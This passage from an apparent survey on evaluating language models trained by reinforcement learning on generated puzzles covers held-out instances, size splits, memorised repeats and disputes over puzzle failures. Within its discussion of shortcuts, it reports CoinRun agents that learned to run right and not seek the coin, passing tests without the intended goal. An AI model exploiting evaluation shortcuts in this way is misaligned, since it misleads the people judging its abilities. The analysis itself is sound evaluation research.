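Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the original advantage was familiarity with the task. The result fits that conclusion, but practice might also have taught the base model some reasoning, and then equal scores afterwards would not show where the advantage came from. Scores were nearly the same when the models practised on half of the questions and were tested on the other half, so memory of particular questions is not the explanation. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its advantage. It had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of training can improve reasoning itself.

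### Low scores after training

The argument applies only to high scores. In the illustration, a model with the wider ability has a 0.02 chance of scoring below 90% after training, and a model without it has a 0.1 chance. A low score therefore reduces the evaluator's belief that the model has the ability from 50% to 17%, compared with 18% before training.

However, training would reduce the share of models that score below the mark from 55 in 100 to 6 in 100. Averaged over all possible results, the change in the evaluator's belief after seeing a score would fall from 35 percentage points to 4. The test can still catch an occasional failure, but it is of little use for telling models apart in general.

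A low score can also result from a problem in training or from a verifier that rejects valid answers, as the light-up verifier in *Enigmata* did. An evaluator should rule out both before concluding that the model lacks an ability.

### Comparing models with equal practice

Equal training might at least make comparisons between models fair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They tested 56 base models and found that, with the same amount of computing in initial training, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and 19 points on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. After they trained every model on the same task data, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, the newer models no longer had a significant lead.

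To check the method, they created a similar advantage by giving some older models extra training on the task. The advantage disappeared once all the models had trained on the task.

Generators should make this remedy easier to apply to puzzles, because they can supply the practice data. But even a fair comparison can be uninformative. If every model scores 98% after practice, the test cannot rank them, and the high scores are still weak evidence that any of them has the wider ability. Giving all models the same additional practice may also fail to cancel the advantage of a model that has already had far more, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that removing such an advantage generally takes a lot of training.

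If models still differ after equal practice, the differences may reflect how well each model learns as well as what it could do before. Chollet proposes testing how well systems learn by comparing how much practice each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. An evaluator could do this with a puzzle generator, but would need to know how much each model had practised beforehand.

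## Held-out instances from a generator the model has practised on

The weakest held-out test uses the same generator and settings as training and changes only the random seeds. Its puzzles are held-out instances, which come from the training generator but are absent from training. The default evaluation set in *ReasoningGymEnv* works this way.

A test on held-out instances measures interpolation, or how well a model handles new puzzles within the range it has practised on. The test contains no larger puzzles, new rules or new combinations of skills, so a method that fails on all of these could still earn full marks if it works on the generator's usual output.

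### How many test puzzles are repeats

New draws protect against recall only if the generator can make enough different puzzles, and a short calculation gives the share of repeats.

Suppose a generator can produce N equally likely instances, and training uses m independent draws. One draw misses a given test puzzle with probability 1 − 1/N, so all m draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^m. When N is large, this is close to exp(−m/N). The expected share of test puzzles that the model has already seen is therefore

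share seen ≈ 1 − exp(−m/N).

The prime-factorization generator has 999 possible questions, so about 63% of test questions would repeat training questions after 1,000 training draws, and about 99% would after 5,000.

CoinRun, one of the game tests that Chollet criticized, has a much larger N. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible seeds, and one of their agents trained on about 2 million levels. If the test seeds came from the same range, about 0.05% of test levels would be repeats from training, or roughly five in 10,000 test episodes, which is too few to affect the average score.

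The formula assumes that all instances are equally likely. If some are more likely than others, a short training run produces more repeats than the formula predicts. The share is then roughly m × Σp_i², where p_i is the probability of instance i, and this sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. N can also vary greatly with difficulty. The sorting family has an enormous number of eight-number lists, but only a million lists of three whole numbers below 100.

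Four-by-four Sudoku is harder to classify because a new puzzle can have a solution that the model has already seen in training. There are only 288 completed grids, but a generator that blanks eight of the 16 cells can produce about 3.7 million combinations of grid and blanks. After 10,000 training puzzles, fewer than 0.3% of test puzzles would be exact repeats, so a search for duplicates would find almost none. Yet each completed grid would have been a correct answer about 35 times. A model could solve new puzzles by recalling a grid that matches the visible digits, without deducing anything from the rows and columns.

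For this puzzle, the useful value of N is 288, the number of answers a model would have to remember. A training set of 1,000 puzzles would cover about 97% of them. A trained model's score on new puzzles cannot show whether it relies on recall.

### What CoinRun and Procgen tested

Researchers used generated levels to study overfitting in game-playing agents before they used puzzle generators to train language models. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, then tested all nine on new levels. The agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and noticeably even with 16,000. The agent trained on unlimited levels did best on the new levels.

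*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to Procgen, a set of 16 games. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before their scores on new levels matched their training scores. In another experiment, agents that practised on levels in a fixed order became competent at the first few, but when the levels came in a random order, they turned out to have learned almost nothing general about the game.

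The standard Procgen test of generalization allows only 500 training levels per game. This limit makes the test informative, because an agent that memorizes those levels will do badly on new ones. The CoinRun paper considers training agents on unlimited levels and comparing how fast they learn, but judges a fixed training set more useful because an agent can learn faster without generalizing better.

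Developers who train language models on a puzzle generator usually have no limit on the number of training puzzles. If every training puzzle is new, training already measures performance on new puzzles, and a separate test with the same generator settings adds almost no information. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reported that generated levels helped agents overcome overfitting to a fixed set of levels, but that the agents could then overfit to the distribution of generated levels.

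### Shortcuts that new instances do not expose

Agents trained on CoinRun can also overfit to the generator's distribution. The generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent can earn the reward by learning to run right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was moved to a random accessible place after training, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

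*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin was moved. A baseline that cycled randomly through three rightward movements collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. New levels from the original generator would never have exposed the agent's shortcut of moving right instead of seeking the coin, because they all have the coin on the right.

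Changing the generator fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere in the level.

Puzzle generators can leave similar regularities. The simplest is an uneven spread of answers. If 80% of the answers to a yes/no puzzle are "yes", a model that always says yes will score 80% on any number of new instances. Wording can have a similar effect. If a generator always states the same rules in the same words, a model can recognize the puzzle from its opening line and skip the rules.

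Other regularities come from the way a generator constructs its solutions. Suppose a nine-by-nine Sudoku generator always starts from a grid whose top rows are 123 456 789, 456 789 123 and 789 123 456, with the remaining rows built on the same pattern, and then applies the rule-preserving shuffles described earlier. Exchanging digits alone turns one grid into 362,880, and swapping rows and columns produces many times more. But in all of them, any three digits that share a row in one box also share a row in the boxes beside it. A model that learned this pattern could fill in cells that the ordinary rules leave undecided, and it would fail on Sudoku puzzles from other sources. Adding more starting grids would remove most of the advantage.

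A generator can also counter shortcuts. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) describes logic puzzles that each show a model several small "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects and a general rule that some objects break. The model has to write one formula that picks out the exceptions in every world while marking as few objects as possible. Many wrong formulas fit a few worlds by accident, so the generator searches for such formulas while building each puzzle and adds worlds that rule them out.

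Batzoglou then checks each formula on fresh worlds. In two versions of the task, the number of unnecessary exceptions roughly doubled on these worlds. In the third version, where some facts are unknown and a formula must work whatever they are, formulas that fitted the original worlds often failed on the fresh ones. Leading models of early 2026 therefore gave answers that depended partly on the examples in the prompt, even though the generator was designed to block shortcuts. The models were not known to have practised on these puzzles, so the result does not measure the effect of training.

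### Equal scores and different methods

A model can also use a sound method on familiar puzzles and abandon it elsewhere. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to work backwards through short programs. Each prompt gives a function's code and an output string, and the model must find two inputs that produce that output. The familiar test tasks had the same format and difficulty as the training tasks but used functions the model had not practised on, which is slightly stricter than changing only the seeds.

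The trained model scored about 90% on these tasks. In 85% of its answers, it worked back through the function step by step instead of guessing whole strings. When the functions changed the length of the string, which the training functions never did, its accuracy fell to 6%. On those tasks, it worked step by step in fewer than half of its answers and often listed possible strings until it ran out of space. Another language model sorted the answers by method, so the shares are approximate.

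Pang and Wang trained a second model on an equal mix of these tasks and tasks with exactly one correct input. It scored about the same as the first model on the familiar tasks but much better on the functions that changed length, a difference that an evaluator using only the familiar test would have missed.

### From 0% to 100% on Manufactoria

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a striking rise in performance on new puzzles from a family the model has practised on. Its benchmark, DELTA, uses generated programming problems to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve a type of problem it could not solve before, and whether that skill transfers.

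To study learning, Sun and colleagues used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories to sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols, such as RBRR. Some factory parts remove the first symbol and send the robot along a path chosen by that symbol's colour, and others add a symbol to the end. Sun and colleagues invented 14 puzzle families and a text notation for factories, so that neither could have appeared in a model's earlier training data. The model answers with a complete factory, and the verifier runs it on a set of test tapes.

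In the Manufactoria-HAS family, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given string, such as BRRR. The dataset has 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

Sun and colleagues compared three reward schemes:

| Reward during training | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the factory handles every tape correctly, otherwise 0 | No progress, because every attempt scored 0 |
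| The share of tapes that the factory handles correctly | Partial scores rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of factories fully correct |
| The share of tapes at first, then only 1 or 0 | Fewer than 1% fully correct for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

After training with the third scheme, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", meaning a long period of apparent failure followed by abrupt success on new examples. They made it happen sooner by reusing earlier successful answers or by showing the model which tapes its factory had got wrong, though the second method made training less stable.

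Practice on easier families could replace the partial-credit stage, but only if the families were suitable. Training on puzzles about matching patterns led to success on Manufactoria-HAS, while training on similarly difficult puzzles about comparing binary numbers did not. Partial credit was not enough on a harder family, Manufactoria-PREPEND, where the factory must add symbols to the front of the tape. The model never produced a fully correct factory, even after training directly on that family.

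The jump on Manufactoria-HAS is good evidence that the model learned a reusable method, because memory of the training puzzles alone would not produce correct factories for 100 new strings. Memorization is a concern because, at the default 48 prompts per step, the model would have seen each training puzzle about 29 times during the 450-step plateau.

Those strings may still have been close to the practised ones. The published examples have three to five symbols in up to four colours, and there are only 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,344 such strings. If most of the puzzles fall in this range, the training set could cover about half of them, and nearly every test string would probably differ from a training string by one symbol.

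The result is also evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing correct answers more frequent. However, a score of 0% at pass@128 does not prove that the model could never have succeeded. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, no successes in 12,800 attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.02%, at the 95% confidence level.

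Sun and colleagues print the model's answers to the BRRR puzzle before and after training. Before training, the model proposed a suitable approach, tracking how much of the string the factory had matched. But its program broke the rules of the notation, and its design rejected any tape that did not start with BRRR. After training, the model wrote a valid factory that went back to an earlier stage whenever a match failed. In this example, training taught the model to carry out an idea it could already describe. That is a real gain in ability, but one example cannot show how much of the overall improvement came from learning the notation and how much from learning to design factories.

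The 100% score is also little evidence of ability outside this puzzle family. To solve these puzzles on first sight, a model would have to learn an unfamiliar notation from the instructions and design a machine in it. The trained model had hundreds of training steps to learn both. Sun and colleagues study transfer separately, using simulations of bouncing objects that include unseen combinations of skills.

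### ProRL on *Reasoning Gym* puzzles

The same question about new abilities applies to NVIDIA's ProRL models, one of which Zeng and colleagues trained further. Sun and colleagues note that ProRL's developers reported gains on *Reasoning Gym* puzzles that the original model did badly on, and took the gains as a sign that long training extends what a model can do.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested that interpretation in *The Invisible Leash*. They compared ProRL-1.5B-v1 with the model it started from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on *Reasoning Gym*, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question. They concentrated on tasks that ProRL's developers had described as hard for the original model.

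| Result as the number of attempts grows | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The original model catches up | Nine | Hard graph coloring: 12% against ProRL's 96% with one attempt, and 100% for both with 2,048 |
| ProRL keeps its lead | Three (arc_1d, boxnet and graph_color_vertex20) | ProRL stays ahead up to the largest number of attempts shown |
| The original model overtakes | Three (leg_counting, family_relationships and power_function) | Leg counting: 4% against ProRL's 28% with one attempt, but 40% against 30% with 1,024 |

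On the nine tasks where both models eventually solved everything, training mainly made the model produce correct answers more reliably. This is useful because users rarely want to sort through 2,000 attempts, but a rise from 12% to 96% on new puzzles need not indicate an ability the original model lacked. The three tasks on which ProRL kept its lead are better evidence that training extended the model's abilities.

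Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains across a wider range of mathematics and other questions. ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 36 questions that the original model never solved, but failed to solve 163 that the original model had solved.

A model that guesses can look more capable than it is when it gets a very large number of attempts. The answer to a leg-counting puzzle is a single whole number, so some of the original model's successes in 1,024 attempts may be luck. Lucky guesses are less likely in graph colouring, because a random assignment of colours to a large graph will almost always break a rule.

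Whether ProRL's lead on a task reflects practice or transfer depends on which task families and settings its training covered.

### When training on the test questions adds almost nothing

The MATH and HeadQA results discussed earlier, from *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, were for a 7-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model. All scores are for the test questions:

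| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the training questions | After training on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 62.2% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| GSM8K | 83.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| DeepScaler (competition mathematics) | 33.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| HeadQA | 55.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% |

The gap stayed below 2% with a second training algorithm, with a Llama model and on three further sets of reasoning questions. Closing it did not always take much training data. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 73.6% with a tenth of the training questions and 74.0% with all of them.

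The large gains on HeadQA should be treated with some caution because the paper reports the same scores for the two models before training (54.96% and 52.24%) as for the copies that received supervised training on the test questions. One set may be a copying error. The comparison between the last two columns does not depend on these figures.

Chen and colleagues conclude that success on unseen questions is no longer a sufficient test of generalization for models trained this way. Another explanation for the small gap is that models memorize answers slowly under reinforcement learning, since a reward of 1 or 0 carries much less information than a worked solution. On either explanation, testing on held-out questions from the same source added little to the training results. Chen and colleagues used fixed collections of questions, but their conclusion should apply at least as strongly to generators,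 because a generator's training and test puzzles come from the same program.

Chen and colleagues then looked for weaknesses that the ordinary test had missed. For a distribution test, they collected 44,785 mathematics problems and used a language model's numerical representation of each text to measure similarity. They trained on 2,000 closely related problems, sorted the rest into five groups by their distance from that set, and tested on 80 problems from each group. The figures below are changes from the score before training, in percentage points:

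| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models suggests that training helped more on problems that were more similar to the practised ones. The evidence that training did harm on the most distant problems is weaker, because losses of 2.5 and 3.75 points are only two or three problems out of 80.

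For their counterfactual test, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to replace a familiar mathematical rule in a problem with a false one, state the new rule in the question and work out the new answer. One problem redefines the number of divisors so that the usual calculation adds values instead of multiplying them. Under that rule the answer for 12 is 3 + 2 = 5, but the model gave the ordinary answer, 3 × 2 = 6. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on a set of standard problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. The smaller model scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

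Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% of them unambiguous and 95% solvable, so faulty questions probably account for only a small part of the drop. Chen and colleagues interpret the rest as a preference for memorized rules over reasoning. But the comparison doesn't include the models' scores from before reinforcement learning. The original models may have ignored the new rules just as often, because their earlier training had included the ordinary rules many times. Altered rules can show the effects of practising on a generator only if researchers test the model before and after that practice.

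## Held-out sizes and difficulty levels

A size split trains a model on the smaller or easier instances of a task family and tests it on larger or harder ones with the same rules. The designer picks a complexity measure δ, a number that should rise with difficulty (such as the length of a list), and a cutoff δ₀. Training puzzles have δ ≤ δ₀ and test puzzles have δ > δ₀.

A high score above the cutoff suggests that the model has learned a procedure, not just a range of cases, much as a child who has learned long multiplication on three-digit numbers can multiply six-digit numbers. Shortcuts tied to the practised sizes, such as a memorized set of four-by-four Sudoku grids, stop working above the cutoff, so a model without the procedure is less likely to score high there. This gives a high score more evaluation value. It is still evidence about only one task family, because a model that can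 sort lists of any length may still be very bad at Sudoku.

A low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack a general procedure, or it may have one but make a mistake in a longer solution. It may also run out of tokens before it finishes. Some puzzles may be harder than their size suggests or have no solution.

### Difficulty levels in *OMEGA*

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, ran size splits on generated mathematics problems. Their benchmark has 40 generators in six areas: arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic and puzzles. Each generator isolates one solution strategy and sorts its problems into levels, using a measure specific to the task family:

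| Task family | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor (GCD) | Digits in the numbers | 4–7 | 10–12 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25 or more |
| Matrix rank | Rows | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Letter distribution (counting ways to put letters into boxes) | Letters | 4–6 | 6–8 | 9–10 | 11 | 12 |
| Zebra Logic (matching people to houses and attributes from clues) | People or attributes, whichever is more | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

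In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2, then tested on 100 new problems from those levels (in-distribution) and 100 from level 3 (out-of-distribution).

The gains varied widely between areas. On Zebra Logic, where the original model scored 30%, training added 61 percentage points at the practised levels and 53 at level 3. In geometry, where the original model scored below 15%, training added 31 points at the practised levels but only 8 at level 3. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained an average of 51 points at the practised levels and 24 at level 3. After training, neither model solved any level 3 letter-distribution problems. Gains were also small on *OMEGA*'s tests of combined skills and of new strategies.

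Zebra Logic is the best evidence that the model learned a procedure that extends to larger puzzles. Level 3 is only one step above the training range, but that step increases the number of possible arrangements from 6³ = 216, for three people with three attributes each, to 24⁴ = 331,776, for four people with four attributes each. A model that had learned to try arrangements one by one would have had trouble with the larger puzzles.

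The GCD results were much weaker. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10% and left accuracy at level 5 at 3%. Training on levels 1 to 4 also left accuracy at level 5 at 3%. Sun, Hu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning alone may not improve performance at a level where the original model almost always fails. These scores reflect very few successes, since a rise from 6% to 10% is only four more problems solved per 100.

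### Errors add up in longer solutions

Suppose a model carries out each step of a solution correctly 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. It will solve 90% of puzzles that take 10 steps, 74% of those that take 30 and 37% of those that take 100. The model uses the same correct method every time, so lower accuracy on larger puzzles does not by itself show that a model lacks the algorithm.

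In general, if each step succeeds independently with probability a and the solution has L steps, then

chance of a correct solution = a^L.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a compounding-error model of this kind and works out how L grows with the size N in several puzzles. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of labelled blocks. In Checkers Jumping, two sets of checkers swap places along a line. The Tower of Hanoi is a stack of disks that the solver must move to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The percentages below apply the 99% figure to the shortest solutions:

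| Puzzle | Moves needed | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 8 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | N, if each block moves once | 97% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Checkers Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 | 86% | 70% | 45% | 30% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | 93% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |

A model that is equally reliable per move in all three puzzles would seem to master Blocks World and fail at the Tower of Hanoi. Comparing the two at "size 8" would be meaningless, because Blocks World takes 8 moves at that size and the Tower of Hanoi takes 255. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by plotting accuracy against the number of moves.

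Evaluators can also check whether accumulated errors explain a decline. Under the formula, the logarithm of accuracy falls linearly as L grows, so they can estimate a from small puzzles, predict the scores on large ones and see whether the actual scores fall much more steeply. The prediction is only a guide, because a model that checks its work can score higher, and longer numbers or larger grids can make each step less reliable.

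The GCD scores fit the formula surprisingly well. If the number of steps is proportional to the number of digits, a level 5 problem takes about one and a half times as many steps as a level 3 problem. The trained model's 10% accuracy at level 3 then implies 0.10^1.5, or about 3%, at level 5, and the original model's 6% implies about 1.5%. Real improvement at carrying out the steps might therefore have added only one or two correct answers in 100 at level 5, too few for the test to detect. The close match may be a coincidence, but the flat score at level 5 is only weak evidence that training taught the model nothing useful for larger numbers.

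Accumulated errors may also explain a result from Sun, Hu and colleagues, who gave leading models of early 2025 up to 32 attempts at each letter-distribution problem. The chance of at least one correct answer approached 100% at low levels but fell to zero at level 6. The researchers' own solver needed 1,059 search steps for a typical level 6 problem. At 99% accuracy per step, a model following the same procedure would succeed about once in 42,000 attempts, so 32 attempts would hardly help. Sun, Hu and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that extra attempts cannot overcome fundamental limits of transformers, the type of neural network behind these models.

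Their study of matrix rank is better evidence that accumulated slips were not the only cause of failure. The usual method, Gaussian elimination, is a fixed routine whose steps are easy to check. They had another model, o4-mini, label each reasoning step in DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers as a calculation, a guess about the answer or something else. Calculation fell from about 65% of the reasoning at level 1 to less than 40% at level 7, while the share of guesses rose. DeepSeek-R1's calculations were more often correct at the higher levels, so it seems to have failed on large matrices partly because it stopped calculating.

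Even so, DeepSeek-R1 may have had the method and abandoned a routine it could have finished. In about 38% of its wrong answers to level 1 problems across the benchmark, it had reached the correct answer and then changed it.

### The easy and hard settings of *Reasoning Gym*

In their early-2025 tests, Stojanovski and colleagues also measured how far scores fell between the easy and the hard settings. These are the steepest drops for o3-mini, in percentage points, with DeepSeek-R1's for comparison:

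| Category | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | −71.9 | −61.8 |
| Graphs | −33.8 | −29.6 |
| Geometry | −33.1 | −11.8 |
| Algorithms | −25.6 | −27.9 |

Newer models may lose much less. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that the models they tested had "shallow competencies" and may have been applying solution templates instead of robust strategies.

That is possible, but accumulated errors alone could account for the size of many of the drops. A model with 99% accuracy per step would fall from 90% to 55% if the hard setting lengthened a solution from 10 steps to 60. A drop of 72 points would need a much greater increase in length, or another cause. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would need the number of steps in each puzzle as well as its setting. The comparison is also not strictly a size split, because it is unknown which settings, if any, the two models had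 practised on.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In the summer of 2025, researchers argued publicly about how to interpret models' failures on large puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. It compared models that reason at length before answering with similar models that do not, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and gave both kinds equal computing budgets. The non-reasoning models did better on simple puzzles, and the reasoning models on puzzles of medium complexity. Both kinds failed on the most complex puzzles, however much computing they had.

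One objection concerned the length of the answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that a model may fail on a large Tower of Hanoi because it runs out of tokens before it can write down the solution. The number of tokens it needs depends heavily on the required format. These estimates use the comment's figure of ten tokens per move, which corrects an earlier version that gave five:

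| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list the moves once | Tokens to repeat the growing list at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | About 4,800 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | About 81,000 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | About 5.2 million |

For example, a budget of 64,000 tokens would allow 12 disks if the model listed the moves once, but only six if it repeated the whole list at every move. So an evaluator could turn success into failure just by changing the answer format.

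A later experiment weakened this objection. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested models only on the Tower of Hanoi, with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No output reached the limit, so the paper concludes that running out of tokens was not the main constraint. However, a model may also stop early, before it reaches the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that token use in the original experiments dropped sharply once the puzzles exceeded what the models could solve, and suggests that the models were reducing their effort. DeepSeek-R1's shift from calculating to guessing on large matrices may be a similar effect.

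The other main objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, N pairs, each an actor and an agent, must cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another pair's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* states that the puzzle has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. The original experiments included such puzzles. Even a perfect solver would score zero on them, so failures on them are not evidence about a model's reasoning.

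This second objection does not apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size, but errors can accumulate quickly there. To have an even chance of solving ten disks, a model would need about 99.93% accuracy on each of the 1,023 moves. Failure could mean that the model had no method or that it made one slip in a thousand moves. Asking for a short program that prints the moves may not distinguish these cases, because the standard program appears in many textbooks and a model could recall it.

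Output limits also matter for models that researchers train themselves. Sun, Hu and colleagues capped their trained models' responses at 6,336 tokens. They estimated that an average letter-distribution problem takes about 3,600 tokens at level 3, 8,900 at level 4 and 14,000 at level 5, allowing 20 tokens per solver step. A level 3 solution would fit under the cap, but one at level 4 or 5 would not unless the model found a shorter method. They made these estimates to show that leading models, which can handle at least 128,000 tokens, had enough room. There is no such estimate for GCD, so the cap may have contributed to the 3% score at level 5.

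### Larger puzzles that are not harder

A size split also depends on a complexity measure that tracks difficulty. The number of digits is an imperfect measure even for GCD. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, divides one number by the other, then repeats with the remainder. It takes three divisions for 21,385 and 2,961, a pair that appears in *OMEGA*, but eight for 21,388 and 2,961, which have the same number of digits. The first pair takes fewer because its numbers share the large factor 329.

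A larger grid can even be simpler. In one of *OMEGA*'s training examples, the task is to count the paths that move only right or up through a six-by-six grid with nine scattered blocked cells. There are 12. In one of its test problems, the grid is ten by ten, but the nine blocked cells form a wall with a single gap. Every path has to go through the gap, which leaves only ten paths and makes them simple to count.

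Random satisfiability (SAT) problems are the classic example in computer science of how a larger problem can be easier. The solver has to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. If each condition involves three variables, problems are usually easy when there are few conditions, because many choices work. They are also easier when there are very many conditions, because contradictions appear quickly. The hardest problems tend to have about 4.3 conditions per variable. With 100 variables, a test using 1,000 conditions could therefore be easier than training problems with 430.

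In Sudoku, too, the number of given digits is a poor guide to difficulty. A puzzle with 25 digits may need only simple eliminations, while one with 30 may need long chains of "if this cell is a 4" reasoning. Test puzzles with fewer given digits than the training puzzles might therefore be no harder.

Zeng and colleagues designed the difficulty levels in *RLVE-Gym* to limit this problem. In each environment, a model that can solve every problem at a higher level must also be able to solve those at a lower one. For example, a model that can sort any list of eight numbers can sort any list of seven by adding a number smaller than all the others and removing it after sorting. This orders the levels within each task family, but it does not guarantee that every puzzle at a higher level is harder.

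The levels also cannot be compared across families. In sorting, each level makes the list about 10% longer. In Sudoku, the largest possible grid grows from 4×4 at level 0 to 9×9 at level 1 and 16×16 at level 2.

### How adaptive training moves the cutoff

A size split works only if the model has not practised on the larger sizes. With a generator, a developer can add them by changing one setting, and adaptive training does this automatically. The rule that Zeng and colleagues use, outlined earlier, works as follows in each environment, with h as the highest level currently in use:

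1. The program picks a level at random from the current range, which at first contains only level 0, and generates a puzzle.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at the puzzle. If the puzzle came from level h, the program adds the results to a running count.
3. When the count reaches at least 128 attempts, the program calculates the share that were correct.
4. If the share is at least 90%, the program raises h by one. In either case, it resets the count to zero.
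5. If the range now contains more than four levels, the program drops the lowest one, leaving levels h − 3 to h.

For example, a model that has reached level 12 in sorting practises on levels 9 to 12, where the lists have about seven to nine numbers. The levels have no maximum, so h keeps rising as long as the model passes and the developer keeps training.

Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with three fixed ranges. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting and on multiplication, then tested each copy on 4,000 new problems spread evenly over levels 0 to 19.

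| Training levels | Result compared with adaptive training |
|---|---|
| Fixed, 0 to 1 | Learning stopped once the model had mastered the range |
| Fixed, 0 to 20 | Similar or lower scores, even though the range matched the test |
| Fixed, 0 to 100 | A much smaller share of usable prompts, and lower scores |

The widest range was probably a weak baseline. The formula for list length gives about 41,000 numbers for a level 100 sorting problem. Training limited the model's responses to 8,192 tokens, so even at two tokens per number, the model could not have written out the answers above about level 75.

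The experiment also shows that what a test measures depends on the training range. Nearly all the test problems were from held-out sizes for the copy that trained on levels 0 and 1. The copy that trained on levels 0 to 20 had already seen every size in the test, so only the individual problems were new to it. For the adaptive copy, the boundary between trained and held-out sizes moved throughout training.

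When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 environments at once with adaptive difficulty, the highest level reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. A single model can therefore need a separate cutoff for each task family. The researchers also tried a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment. Although this range covered every level the adaptive runs had reached, the adaptive runs still gave better results, so developers have a practical reason to let difficulty change during training.

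Stojanovski and colleagues found a similar advantage when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to spell words backwards. Training started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones when performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. This model did better than one trained on all lengths from the start, even on the longest words. Its training had included the longest words by then, so the result does not show that the skill extended to unpractised lengths.

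An evaluator can't tell which test sizes are held out without knowing the highest level a model trained on. Suppose a model sorts 20 numbers correctly, which is about level 20. If its training stopped at level 12, the test lists are twice as long as any in its training, and the result is good evidence of a general sorting procedure. If its training reached level 25, with lists of about 32 numbers, the same result shows only that the model can handle familiar sizes. An evaluator can't find the highest level in the public code, because it depends on the model and on how long the developer trained it. The developer would have to publish it for each task family.

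Without records of the sizes used in training, an evaluator could choose sizes so large that no developer is likely to have used them. But then a sound method may fail because of accumulated errors or a token limit, so a low score would be hard to interpret. The Tower of Hanoi has very few usable sizes for this approach, because each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

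## Held-out task families

A held-out family is a task family that contributed no instances to a model's training. For example, a model might train on several hundred kinds of puzzle and then be tested on Futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle that wasn't among them. It has to read the rules in the prompt and find a method that fits them. A routine learned in training may not work, so a high score has more evaluation value than the same score on larger versions of puzzles the model trained on.

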